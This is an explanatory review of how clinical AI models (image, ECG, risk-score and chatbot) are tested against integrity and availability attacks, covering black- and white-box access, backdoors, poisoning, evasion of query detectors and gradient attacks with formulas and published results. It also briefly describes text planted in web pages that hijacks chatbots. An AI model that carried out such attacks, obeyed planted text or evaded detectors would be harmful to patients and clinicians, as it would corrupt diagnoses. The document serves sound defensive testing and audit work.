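# Black-box and white-box robustness testing of clinical AI models against integrity and availability attacks

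## Clinical AI models and the attacks they are tested against

A clinical AI model is a program whose output informs diagnosis, treatment, triage, monitoring or health advice. Its developers fit it to a large collection of past cases instead of writing out its rules, and it then produces outputs for new patients. Before anyone relies on the model, testers can attack it to see how robust it is. Integrity attacks aim to make the model give wrong answers, and availability attacks aim to stop people from using it when they need it. In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box tester can see all of the model's internals, training data and defences.

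### Four kinds of model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a category. One example is BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million biomedical images paired with text. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of healthcare AI security, also reports experiments that used BiomedCLIP to sort images into seven categories, including chest X-rays, brain scans and microscope slides of two types of cancer.

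A signal classifier labels a measurement taken over time, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Entrants in the 2017 PhysioNet/CinC Challenge, a public contest, received 8,528 short ECG recordings and wrote programs to label each one as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), another rhythm, or noise. A 13-layer neural network won, and Chang and colleagues later used it as a target.

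A risk score estimates a patient's outcome from their record. Researchers often build one from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions between 2001 and 2012. The model receives 17 features from the first 48 hours of a stay and predicts whether the patient will survive, which could help a hospital decide where to send staff and equipment.

A health chatbot takes and returns free text, usually using a large language model. *Generative AI in Medical Practice* (Chen and Esmaeilzadeh, 2024) names Sensely and Woebot Health as companies whose assistants explain symptoms, give health information and offer triage advice. Chatbots are harder to score than the other three kinds of model because a paragraph of advice can be mostly sound and still contain one dangerous sentence, whereas an ECG label is either right or wrong. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

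### What a held-out test measures

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes how developers usually build such models. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit examples labelled with the correct answer. Developers alternate training with checking until the model performs well enough, then measure its performance once more on a "held-out" test set, which must be independent of the training data. If the result satisfies them, they deploy the model on new cases.

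Models are tested on held-out data because they can do much better on the examples they were trained on than on new ones. The ECG network reached 98.57% accuracy on its training recordings and 85.08% on the held-out ones. The lower figure is the better estimate of its accuracy on similar new recordings.

Held-out accuracy estimates a model's average performance on ordinary recordings that nobody has tampered with. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails, or interferes with the training to create new failures. Two experiments by Chang and colleagues show how little can be learned about either kind of attack from held-out accuracy. In one, they picked 100 test images that BiomedCLIP had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then used full knowledge of the model to alter the images, shifting no pixel by more than 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, and reduced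 accuracy to 5%.

In the other experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They added a short artificial wave to 5% of the ECG training recordings and made atrial fibrillation the diagnosis it should trigger. The resulting network scored 83.05% on ordinary recordings, two points below the clean network. When a recording contained the wave, the attack succeeded 97.67% of the time. A hospital that checked only held-out accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

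These are laboratory results on public data, and they don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks on real hospitals. Chang and colleagues suggest that attackers could include a patient who wants to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list, a clinician who wants to bill for unnecessary treatment, an insurer whose costs depend on the model's output, and ordinary cybercriminals. As evidence that health workers commit fraud, they cite a US enforcement action against 193 defendants over schemes that cost $1.6 billion. Nothing in their account of that case involves an AI model, so it is evidence only of motive.

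### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long sorted harms by three goals, which Berghoff and colleagues define. Confidentiality means that data are protected against unauthorised access. Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. Availability means that people can always use a service or its data as intended. In US health law, the general rules in eCFR's *Security standards* require covered organisations to ensure all three for electronic health information.

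Those definitions concern data and services in general. For machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a more exact set, written by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They define three kinds of violation:

- An **availability breakdown** is deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services.
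- An **integrity violation** is deliberate interference that forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce the outputs the attacker wants.
- A **privacy compromise** is the leakage of restricted or proprietary information, such as training data or the model's parameters.

For generative systems such as chatbots, they add a fourth category, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

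Vassilev and colleagues include only deliberate attacks in their taxonomy, which leaves out failures such as a model misreading scans from an unfamiliar machine. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh also count biased data, labelling mistakes and a chatbot's invented facts as threats to integrity, alongside sabotage. Both usages are defensible, since a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when it is accidental. But a figure for "integrity failures" describes resistance to attack only under the narrower usage.

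### Three things called an availability attack

Berghoff and colleagues illustrate an availability attack with a spam filter that an attacker has induced to block legitimate messages. The filter still runs but gives wrong answers, which sounds like an integrity failure, yet the practical result is that people cannot use their mail. As this example shows, the term "availability attack" can be applied loosely, and in work on machine learning it covers at least three quite different events.

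One kind of availability attack uses bad training data to ruin a model's accuracy. The attacker wants enough wrong answers to make the model useless and does not care which ones are wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and trace it to early attacks on security software, including spam filters. It can take a lot of bad data. When Chang and colleagues flipped the outcome labels on half of the training records for intensive-care survival, the accuracy of one type of model fell from 88.5% to 11.5%. Flipping a tenth of the labels did not change that model's accuracy. They regard flipping half the labels as generally impractical for a real attacker.

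Flooding, by contrast, doesn't change the model's parameters or accuracy. The attacker sends so many requests that the service runs out of some resource, and other people's requests time out or wait in a queue. This is a familiar form of denial of service, and each request may be ordinary. Flooding fits the wording of the NIST definition because it deliberately disrupts timely access. But Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform hosting a model to traditional cybersecurity, and their list of availability attacks omits flooding. A hospital that used the list as a complete checklist would therefore miss an obvious way to take a chatbot offline.

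An attacker can also slow a model down with very few requests if each one takes an unusual amount of computation. Vassilev and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack. The input defeats the shortcuts that normally make the hardware efficient, so the answer takes longer and uses far more energy. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries. Chatbots that read web pages or documents have a related weakness, because text planted in these sources can make the model carry out a long task before it answers the user, or stop it from using its search tool with a false claim that this is prohibited. The search example fits none of the three descriptions neatly, because the chatbot still responds, perhaps at normal speed, but without one of its functions.

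Each of these three availability attacks needs its own test. To detect a loss of accuracy, testers score the model on clean cases with known answers. To measure the effect of a flood of requests, they increase the number of requests and record response times and errors. Both tests may miss inputs that require unusually heavy computation, because the model can answer them correctly and an ordinary load test uses typical requests. A buyer therefore learns very little from a statement that a clinical model "passed availability testing" unless the tester says which of the three attacks was tried.

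### Evasion and poisoning

Attacks on a model's answers differ in when the attacker interferes. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes an input so that the model errs but leaves the model itself unchanged. The altered X-rays and slides in the BiomedCLIP experiment were evasion attacks. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker tampers with the examples or the parameters, and the fault remains in the finished model.

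An attacker who wants to evade an ECG classifier needs access to the particular recording it will read, which is possible, for example, when patients send in their own measurements from home. Poisoning the classifier requires access to the training data or the supplier months earlier, perhaps at another institution, and affects every hospital that installs the model.

Evasion normally violates integrity, while poisoning can damage either integrity or availability. Which one it damages affects whether ordinary testing will expose it. Berghoff and colleagues point out that poisoning meant to wreck overall accuracy shows up in testing because accuracy drops. Poisoning that degrades only one class of cases is harder to detect because few test examples belong to that class. A backdoor is even harder to detect because natural data almost never contain the trigger, so the test score hardly changes.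 Backdoors also have features of both evasion and poisoning, since the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later place the trigger in an input.

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for an altered input to a finished model. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh also apply it to doctored training data, and warn that a diagnostic model trained on adversarial examples could make wrong diagnoses. In most of the technical literature, however, training on adversarial examples is a defence. Developers generate altered inputs and add them to the training set with correct labels, which are the main difference between this defence and sabotage. The training makes the model harder to fool, but usually less accurate on clean data.

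### A recommendation to test for all of these

Chen and Esmaeilzadeh recommend that health care organisations adopting generative AI test models during development for robustness, generalisability and other vulnerabilities, using methods such as black-box and white-box tests. Generalisability is how well performance holds for patients, hospitals and equipment absent from the training data. For security objectives, they suggest that testers could flood conversational health applications before deployment to assess their resilience and availability, and could use poisoned data to test the stability of a model's performance and its generalisability. They also recommend that organisations routinely reassess all the security objectives once the model is in use.

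This is a viewpoint paper, and Chen and Esmaeilzadeh ran no experiment. They give no request rate for the flood, no share of poisoned records and no pass mark. They cite a 2021 survey of AI security by Hu and colleagues for the flooding and poisoning tests. For black-box and white-box tests, they cite a 2018 computer-vision paper by Mopuri and colleagues, which presents a way to attack classifiers by generating universal perturbations, single alterations that fool a classifier on many different images. This method can show that a tester is able to find faults, but that doesn't establish Chen and Esmaeilzadeh's claim that such tests "can further prevent integrity and availability attacks and data breaches".

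Testing a model does not change it, but it might help prevent attacks if the developers respond by retraining the model, limiting the rate of requests or deciding not to release it. However, developers do not always have a repair for what a test finds, and a pass covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Passing integrity and availability tests also does not rule out a data breach, because a model can withstand a flood of requests, classify every altered image correctly and still leak its training records. Whether testing can prevent an attack may well depend on the kind of test.

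Researchers have studied some attacks and clinical uses more than others. In Chang and colleagues' survey of healthcare AI security, 43.8% of studies concerned evasion and 8.2% concerned availability. Image-based diagnosis accounted for 41.1% of studies and disease risk prediction for 2%. These percentages are best treated as approximate, because the survey collected 101 papers but does not state the total used to calculate them, and the three figures given to one decimal place fit a total of 73. The survey's availability category covers poisoning and energy-latency attacks but not flooding, the test that Chen and Esmaeilzadeh recommend for health chatbots.

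## Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data, while black-box attackers may only be able to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box attackers between these two. Grey-box attackers might know the architecture but not the parameters, or they might have data similar to the training data and know which features the developers computed from it.

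Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define the categories differently in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They use "white-box" for access to the model itself, including its parameters, its internal calculations and the ability to retrain it. They put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Two testers could therefore both report a white-box test when only one had seen the training data. A test report is easier to interpret if it lists exactly what the tester could access.

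### A ladder of access

Six kinds of access matter most in practice, listed here roughly from least to most:

1. The final label. The tester sees "atrial fibrillation" and nothing else. They change the input, check whether the label has flipped, and work their way along the boundary between two labels.
2. Confidence scores. If the model's confidence drops from 93% to 88% after a small change, the tester knows that the change helped, even though the label is the same. With enough queries, they can estimate which changes would help most.
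3. Explanations. Some clinical models also show which parts of the input drove the output. Chang and colleagues warn that attackers can use explanations to strengthen other attacks, and cite a study that combined them with queries to craft misleading drug reviews.
4. Gradients and parameters. A gradient gives the effect of each pixel or measurement on the model's error, so the tester can calculate the most damaging changes instead of estimating them. The tester can also interfere with the model's internal values or retrain it to look for hidden behaviour.
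5. Training data. The tester can search for poisoned or mislabelled records.
6. Knowledge of the defences. The tester knows which filters, detectors or special training the developers added, and designs attacks to get around them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Tramèr and colleagues that defeated 13 published defences in this way.

The three kinds of access aren't strictly ordered. A hospital that supplied training records may know the data well but never see the model's parameters. Some attackers have less than black-box access because they can't query the model at all.

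*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compared black-box and white-box attacks on a classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles, which labelled 93.07% of unaltered images correctly. A black-box attack that used confidence scores cut its accuracy to 42.67%, while a white-box attack with the same limit on pixel changes cut it to 2.25%. A version hardened by training on adversarial examples had an accuracy of 82.60% on unaltered images, 81.32% under the black-box attack and 51.59% under the white-box attack. Someone who ran only the black-box attack would have concluded that it barely affected the hardened version.

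### Knowledge, capability and the other meaning of "black box"

What an attacker knows is separate from what they can change. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, including control over the training data, the parameters, the source code and the finished model's inputs. The list also includes the ability to send queries, although attackers use queries mainly to gain knowledge.

*Jekyll* (2021) describes an attacker with a lot of capability and very little knowledge. The attacker breaks into a medical information system and replaces a patient's X-ray or retinal photograph with a generated image that appears to show a disease. This requires only one image of the patient and no knowledge of how the hospital will analyse the replacement. Since a doctor may also look at the replacement, it has to deceive people as well as models. By contrast, a researcher who downloads a published model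 knows every parameter but can't put an altered scan into any hospital's archive.

A good threat model therefore states the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge separately, as *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) does. In that paper, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong classification. The attacker can make subtle changes to images but cannot query the target or see its parameters, and in some scenarios also lacks access to its architecture or development data. The attacker's goal can matter as much as their access. Chang and colleagues' white-box attack on BiomedCLIP cut accuracy to 5% when any wrong category counted as a success, but only to 32% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong category.

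People also call a model a "black box" when nobody can explain how it reaches its answers, but this is separate from black-box access. A white-box tester may have all the parameters of a large neural network and still not understand it. The tester can attack it anyway, because calculating a gradient does not require understanding what the network has learned. Even a simple scoring rule that fits on a page is a black box to a hospital that can only send it patient records and read the scores.

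### Who has which access in health care

Chang and colleagues identify five kinds of potential attacker in health care. The table summarises what each of them could typically see and change.

| Potential attacker | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Usually nothing of the model | Readings or information they supply themselves |
| Clinician | Outputs for the inputs they submit | Those inputs |
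| Company supplying the model | Potentially everything | Training data, and sometimes the parameters |
| Insurer or similar organisation | Little | Little without an accomplice |
| Cybercriminal | Nothing, or part of the design | Data they can reach through weakly protected hospital systems |

Attackers can also pool their access. For the BiomedCLIP test, Chang and colleagues imagined a malicious supplier working with clinicians to label healthy patients as ill and defraud insurers. This is one of the few plausible accounts of who a white-box attacker might be, but a supplier who controls the model could change its output without disguising anything in the image. Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually treat suppliers as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they might snoop on data but would not alter the model's answers.

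A hospital that buys a model through an interface can usually run only black-box tests, while the developer can run both kinds. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in between, in which the developer could let outside testers run white-box attacks on its servers without being able to copy the parameters, or could have the testers work in a secure room on its premises. Other fields have precedents for such access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contract. A hospital that can't negotiate this kind of access can still ask for the developer's own white-box results and a list of the attacks used.

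### Do white-box results bound the risk?

Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. A white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can, and an attacker might one day learn as much as the tester, because secrecy can fail. White-box results therefore bound the risk from any attacker, including one who can only query the system.

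White-box access includes black-box access, since someone with the parameters can still send ordinary queries, but testers with white-box access may run only gradient-based attacks. Some defences make the gradients useless without making the model any more robust (known as gradient masking), so a gradient-based attack can fail where a query-based one works. Casper and colleagues concede that black-box attacks are competitive against language models. Black-box methods often produce prompts in natural language, whereas the leading white-box methods tend to produce unintelligible text. A tester who uses only one approach is likely to miss failures that the other would find.

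White-box testers may also work on a copy of the model without the filters applied in actual use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This advantage holds as long as the interface gives testers the same version that patients and clinicians use.

Good evidence supports the second premise, though it doesn't come from clinical models. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers found source code and security credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about its models. In another case, the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in the headers of emails. Researchers used the scores to train a substitute model, then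 used the substitute to design emails that evaded the real one, without needing Proofpoint's parameters. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers, but this takes a massive number of queries, according to *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025). Other models are already public. Chang and colleagues cite an attack on an open-source program that classifies coronavirus lineages.

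The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Let *f*\* be the largest share of test cases on which some permitted change would make the model fail. Let *f*ᵂ and *f*ᴮ be the shares on which a white-box attack and a black-box attack actually succeed. An attack can only find failures that exist, so

*f*\* ≥ max(*f*ᵂ, *f*ᴮ).

The results give a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Reassuring a hospital would require an upper bound, and therefore proof that no better attack exists. In Eykholt and colleagues' test of the hardened classifier, the white-box attack left 51.59% of answers correct, so the worst-case failure rate was at least 48.41% and could have been much higher. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that can prove an upper bound for some models and some kinds of change, but these methods need a lot of computation or make the model less accurate.

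Even a proven ceiling would cover only the changes the test permitted. The attacker in *Jekyll* replaces the whole image, so a ceiling proven for limited pixel changes would not cover that attack. A bad white-box result is therefore strong evidence that a model is fragile, but a good one is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than black-box access. Black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are worth sending. For example, they would find the ECG backdoor that Chang and colleagues planted only if they happened to send the artificial wave that triggers it. They also can't examine a chatbot's safety filter separately from the model behind it. When they find a failure, they learn little about its cause, and training the model on the failed examples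 may not fix the underlying problem.

White-box access doesn't solve all of this. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing large models was still an open challenge when they wrote.

The working algorithm auditor mathbabe disagreed with them in a blog post, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). In mathbabe's view, an audit should find out whether an algorithm is harming people, and engineers should work out why. The auditor doesn't have to invent inputs either, because historical records show how the system treated real people. Mathbabe considers understanding the algorithm an unattainable goal, since even the programmers don't really understand it.

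This is a good reply when the harm shows up in ordinary cases. If a model gives Black patients worse care, an auditor can see that in the records without access to the model's parameters. But historical records contain few deliberate attacks, and perhaps none against a new model. To test how the model would respond to an attack, an auditor has to create the inputs, and Casper and colleagues are right that greater access makes this easier.

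### Are white-box attackers realistic?

Eykholt and colleagues think that researchers have assumed attackers can do more than is realistic. One of their examples is a 2023 paper about a hospital system that flags staff who open patients' records without good reason. The system is a security model, not a clinical one, but the paper assumes that a nurse or doctor has white-box access to it. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get hold of a model that the IT department runs and hide the many queries needed to study it. An IT worker might have the access, but could bypass the model altogether.

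The attacker also needs to know which records other staff have opened. With the complete log, the attack hid the attacker's intended access 77% of the time, and the extra accesses made as cover escaped detection 100% of the time. With only part of the log, those figures fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of one week's log is 24,749 accesses, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. The estimate of 140 is probably too low, because it counts one access per patient and leaves out what staff can see of their colleagues' work, but the true number would have to be more than 170 times higher to reach 24,749.

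Black-box attackers usually have to send many similar queries in a row, which a defender can detect. Eykholt and colleagues added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50. It caught the black-box attack on the hardened image classifier in 87 of 100 trials, but in only 67 when the attacker sent 35 rounds of benign queries between attempts. Longer gaps could reduce detection further, but the attack would take more time and queries.

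Some attacks need less probing. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) points out that people who submit data to a model can influence it without access to the model or the computers that run it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Finlayson and colleagues as evidence that partial knowledge of a medical model and its data is enough for an effective attack, and mentions insurance fraud as a motive. So the objection to white-box attackers doesn't rule out grey-box attackers.

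Neither Vassilev and colleagues nor Eykholt and colleagues include a deployed clinical model among their real-world cases of evasion. Most of the cases they describe are crude. In the second half of 2020, an identity service used by US state agencies recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them using masks or deepfakes. Attackers evaded a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than by using the optimised attacks that researchers study. The lack of clinical cases could mean that nobody has tried such an attack, or that hospitals have mistaken successful attacks for ordinary errors.

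Recent evidence about cyberattacks in general also suggests that attackers prefer easy methods. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in attacks using AI agents since September. The main change was speed, and the attackers were not exploiting new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the attacks were cheap and relied on weaknesses such as leaked passwords and misconfigured systems. The NCSC's finding is relevant to both sides of the dispute, although it doesn't concern attacks on clinical models. As Eykholt and colleagues would expect, someone who can log in with a stolen password has little need for a carefully altered scan. But leaked credentials and a misconfigured server also exposed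 Clearview AI's models, and attackers can now search for such mistakes faster and more cheaply, which makes it riskier to assume that a model's parameters will stay secret.

The NCSC advises organisations to limit requests from each account and to watch for unusual behaviour. These measures would hinder an attacker who needs many queries to fool a clinical model, but they would not stop one who has copied the model's parameters and can prepare an altered scan elsewhere.

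## White-box tests for wrong predictions

A white-box test for wrong predictions uses a finished model's parameters to calculate which small changes to a patient's data would make the model err. Trying changes at random is much less informative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would look the same as one that never fails.

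### Setting up a test

The tester first chooses the task and the error that would cause harm. A chest X-ray model that misses a collapsed lung may endanger the patient, while a false alarm usually means someone looks at the image again. If the test counts both errors together, the hospital can't tell which one is easier to cause.

Next, the tester decides what the attacker may change and by how much. Image tests usually set an L∞ limit, which means that no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers often write ε as a fraction of the brightness scale, so 8/255 means eight steps out of 255. An L2 limit instead restricts the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

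The tester then searches for the permitted change that maximises the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. One measure of robustness that Carlini and colleagues describe is

average over cases (*x*, *y*) of [ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ],

where *x* is the original input, *y* is the correct answer, *f* is the model, and the maximum covers every altered input *x*′ within the budget. Nobody can usually calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so testers run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend this case-by-case approach in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images that it had classified correctly, with no overlap between the two sets. Each attack alone suggests an accuracy of 70%, but the tester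 should report 40%.

Finally, the tester repeats the search at several budgets and reports the accuracy at each, starting with unaltered inputs. True worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed failures at the larger budget.

### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of the standard attacks:

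*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)).

The method calculates the gradient ∇ₓ*L* once and uses only its sign, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can go in a direction that soon stops being useful. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

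*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))].

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any feature outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

Testers use the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest change to an input that causes a wrong prediction, rather than the most damaging change of a given size. The attack minimizes a weighted sum of the size of the change and the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's, and repeats the search with different weights. Testers can also require the wrong answer to outscore the correct one by a chosen margin, so that further changes to the input are less likely to restore the correct prediction.

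AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful change, and one uses no gradients, a family covered in the next section. The combination is slower but finds more failures. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) compared attacks on a mortality model. FGSM took an average of 0.055 seconds per attack, with an average success rate of 33%, while AutoAttack took an average of 47 seconds, with an average success rate of 65%.

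### A risk score worked by hand

For example, suppose a small logistic risk score has four features with weights of 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.9. The features are standardised, so a change of 1 means one standard deviation. One patient's weighted sum (the logit) is 0.9, which gives a predicted risk of 1/(1 + e^−0.9) = 0.71. The hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5. This patient really is at high risk, so an attack would cause harm by pushing the prediction below 0.5.

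With ε = 0.3, the worst change lowers the three features with positive weights by 0.3 and raises the one with a negative weight by 0.3. The logit falls by

0.3 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.3 × 3.4 = 1.02,

to −0.12, and the risk falls to 0.47. FGSM finds this change in one step. For a linear score, the direction of the gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD could not do any better.

Of the 16 ways to move all four features up or down by 0.3, only this one crosses the threshold. The next most damaging moves the third feature in the opposite direction and leaves the logit at 0.18, which is a risk of 0.54. If a tester instead drew each change at random between −0.3 and 0.3, only about one attempt in 6,500 would succeed.

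The difference in effect between a calculated change and random noise grows with the number of features. If all the weights are the same size, a calculated change to *d* features moves the logit about √*d* times as far as a typical random pattern of equal steps. The factor is two for four features and about 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features if each pixel has three colour values. Neural networks aren't linear, but they are often close enough to linear near a given image for the same reasoning to apply. This is why a model can classify an image correctly despite ordinary noise and still misclassify it after a much fainter calculated change.

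Now suppose the first feature is age and the attacker can't change it. The other three features can lower the logit by only 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.66, to 0.24. The risk falls only to 0.56, so the attack fails. To succeed without changing age, the attacker would need an ε of about 0.41, compared with 0.26 when age can be changed.

### Clinically valid changes

The risk score therefore passes or fails at ε = 0.3 depending on whether the test assumes that an attacker can change the patient's age. The right assumption depends on the threat model. Someone who tampers with blood pressure readings in a hospital database may be unable to alter an age that appears in a dozen other records, but a patient who fills in an online form can lie about their age.

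Chang and colleagues applied such a rule when they planted a backdoor in an intensive-care survival model. They altered only numerical features that can vary during a stay, such as blood pressure, and left sex and height unchanged. Adding random noise to all the features, as in attacks on images, would have produced records that a basic check could reject.

Liu's test went further, with 247 rules. Some limit individual values, some preserve correlations between features, and others encode medical relationships, such as that a pregnant patient must be female and aged 15 to 50. The test targeted an experimental system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether a person will die within four years. The system's data came from a US health survey with 182,630 records.

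Several of the rules are questionable. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, which would exclude many real patients with high blood pressure. Another requires anyone with diabetes to have high glucose, even though treatment often lowers it. Rules that exclude real patients make the permitted set too small and could hide successful attacks. However, Liu acknowledges that the larger budgets could change a person's age from 20 to 60. The altered record could then describe a plausible patient who is clearly a different person, so a tester needs to check it against the original as well as against medical knowledge.

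Liu's headline success rates are also hard to interpret because they are averages over seven budgets. The largest, 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, lets every answer move from one end of its range to the other. At the smallest budget, 5% of the range, FGSM still succeeded 18% of the time and AutoAttack 37%. These lower figures are better evidence that small changes can fool the system. The reported 97.6% success rate in generating plausible cases means that 41 of 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check of the limits, not that a doctor would find 97.6% of the altered cases believable.

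### Results on medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson and colleagues built models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The models classified 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of unaltered images correctly. After 20 steps of white-box PGD with ε = 0.02, accuracy fell to 0% for all three. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the attack could change each by about five brightness steps. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, so discarding uncertain predictions would not have helped.

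They also tried a visible patch that the attacker optimises once and can then place on any image. It reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three tasks. Control patches made from real images that the models strongly associated with the wrong diagnosis left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the damage came mostly from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the picture.

Finlayson and colleagues followed this with a 2019 article in *Science*, which *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* credits as the first systematic account of such attacks across several medical fields. Later papers disagree about the article's results. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) cites success rates above 90%, whereas Liu cites 15% to 25% and concludes that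 models using tabular data are more vulnerable than image models. The 2018 results alone make that conclusion doubtful.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the three tasks with a range of budgets. The table gives its models' accuracy when no pixel could change by more than 1/255.

| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
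|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

Someone who used only FGSM would have concluded that the skin model kept about a third of its accuracy. On the chest X-rays, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.56% even at 0.3/255. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change that small, so this result is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of what an attacker could put in an archive.

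The chest X-ray model was also poor to begin with. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a diseased image above a healthy one, was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its high accuracy may therefore be due in large part to one category being much more common than the other.

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, for which attacks often need a perturbation budget above 8/255. They suggest this is because medical images contain complex textures that draw the model's attention away from the diseased area, and because developers use networks far larger than these tasks require. But their figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer out of many. A model that chooses between two diagnoses has only one possible wrong answer, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

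Chang and colleagues' more recent PGD attack reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy to 5% at 8/255, which shows that training on millions of varied images did not remove the problem. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit reduced it to 3%. The test used only 100 images, so the true accuracy under the PGD attack could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Chang and colleagues report only one PGD budget, eight times the one in the table, so these results don't show whether BiomedCLIP is more or less robust than the older models.

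All of these tests except the patches limit the size of the change to each image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The attack adds noise to a real X-ray, and the model reconstructs it, guided by a text prompt containing an invented word. The attack uses gradients from the disease classifier to adjust how the system encodes the prompt until the reconstructed X-ray fools the classifier.

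In a test for atelectasis (partial lung collapse), the AUC of one classifier fell from 0.79 to 0.39 under this attack, compared with 0.45 under PGD. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, but for only 73.8% when the task covered many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the visible signs of disease may have changed, so a different answer from the classifier could be correct.

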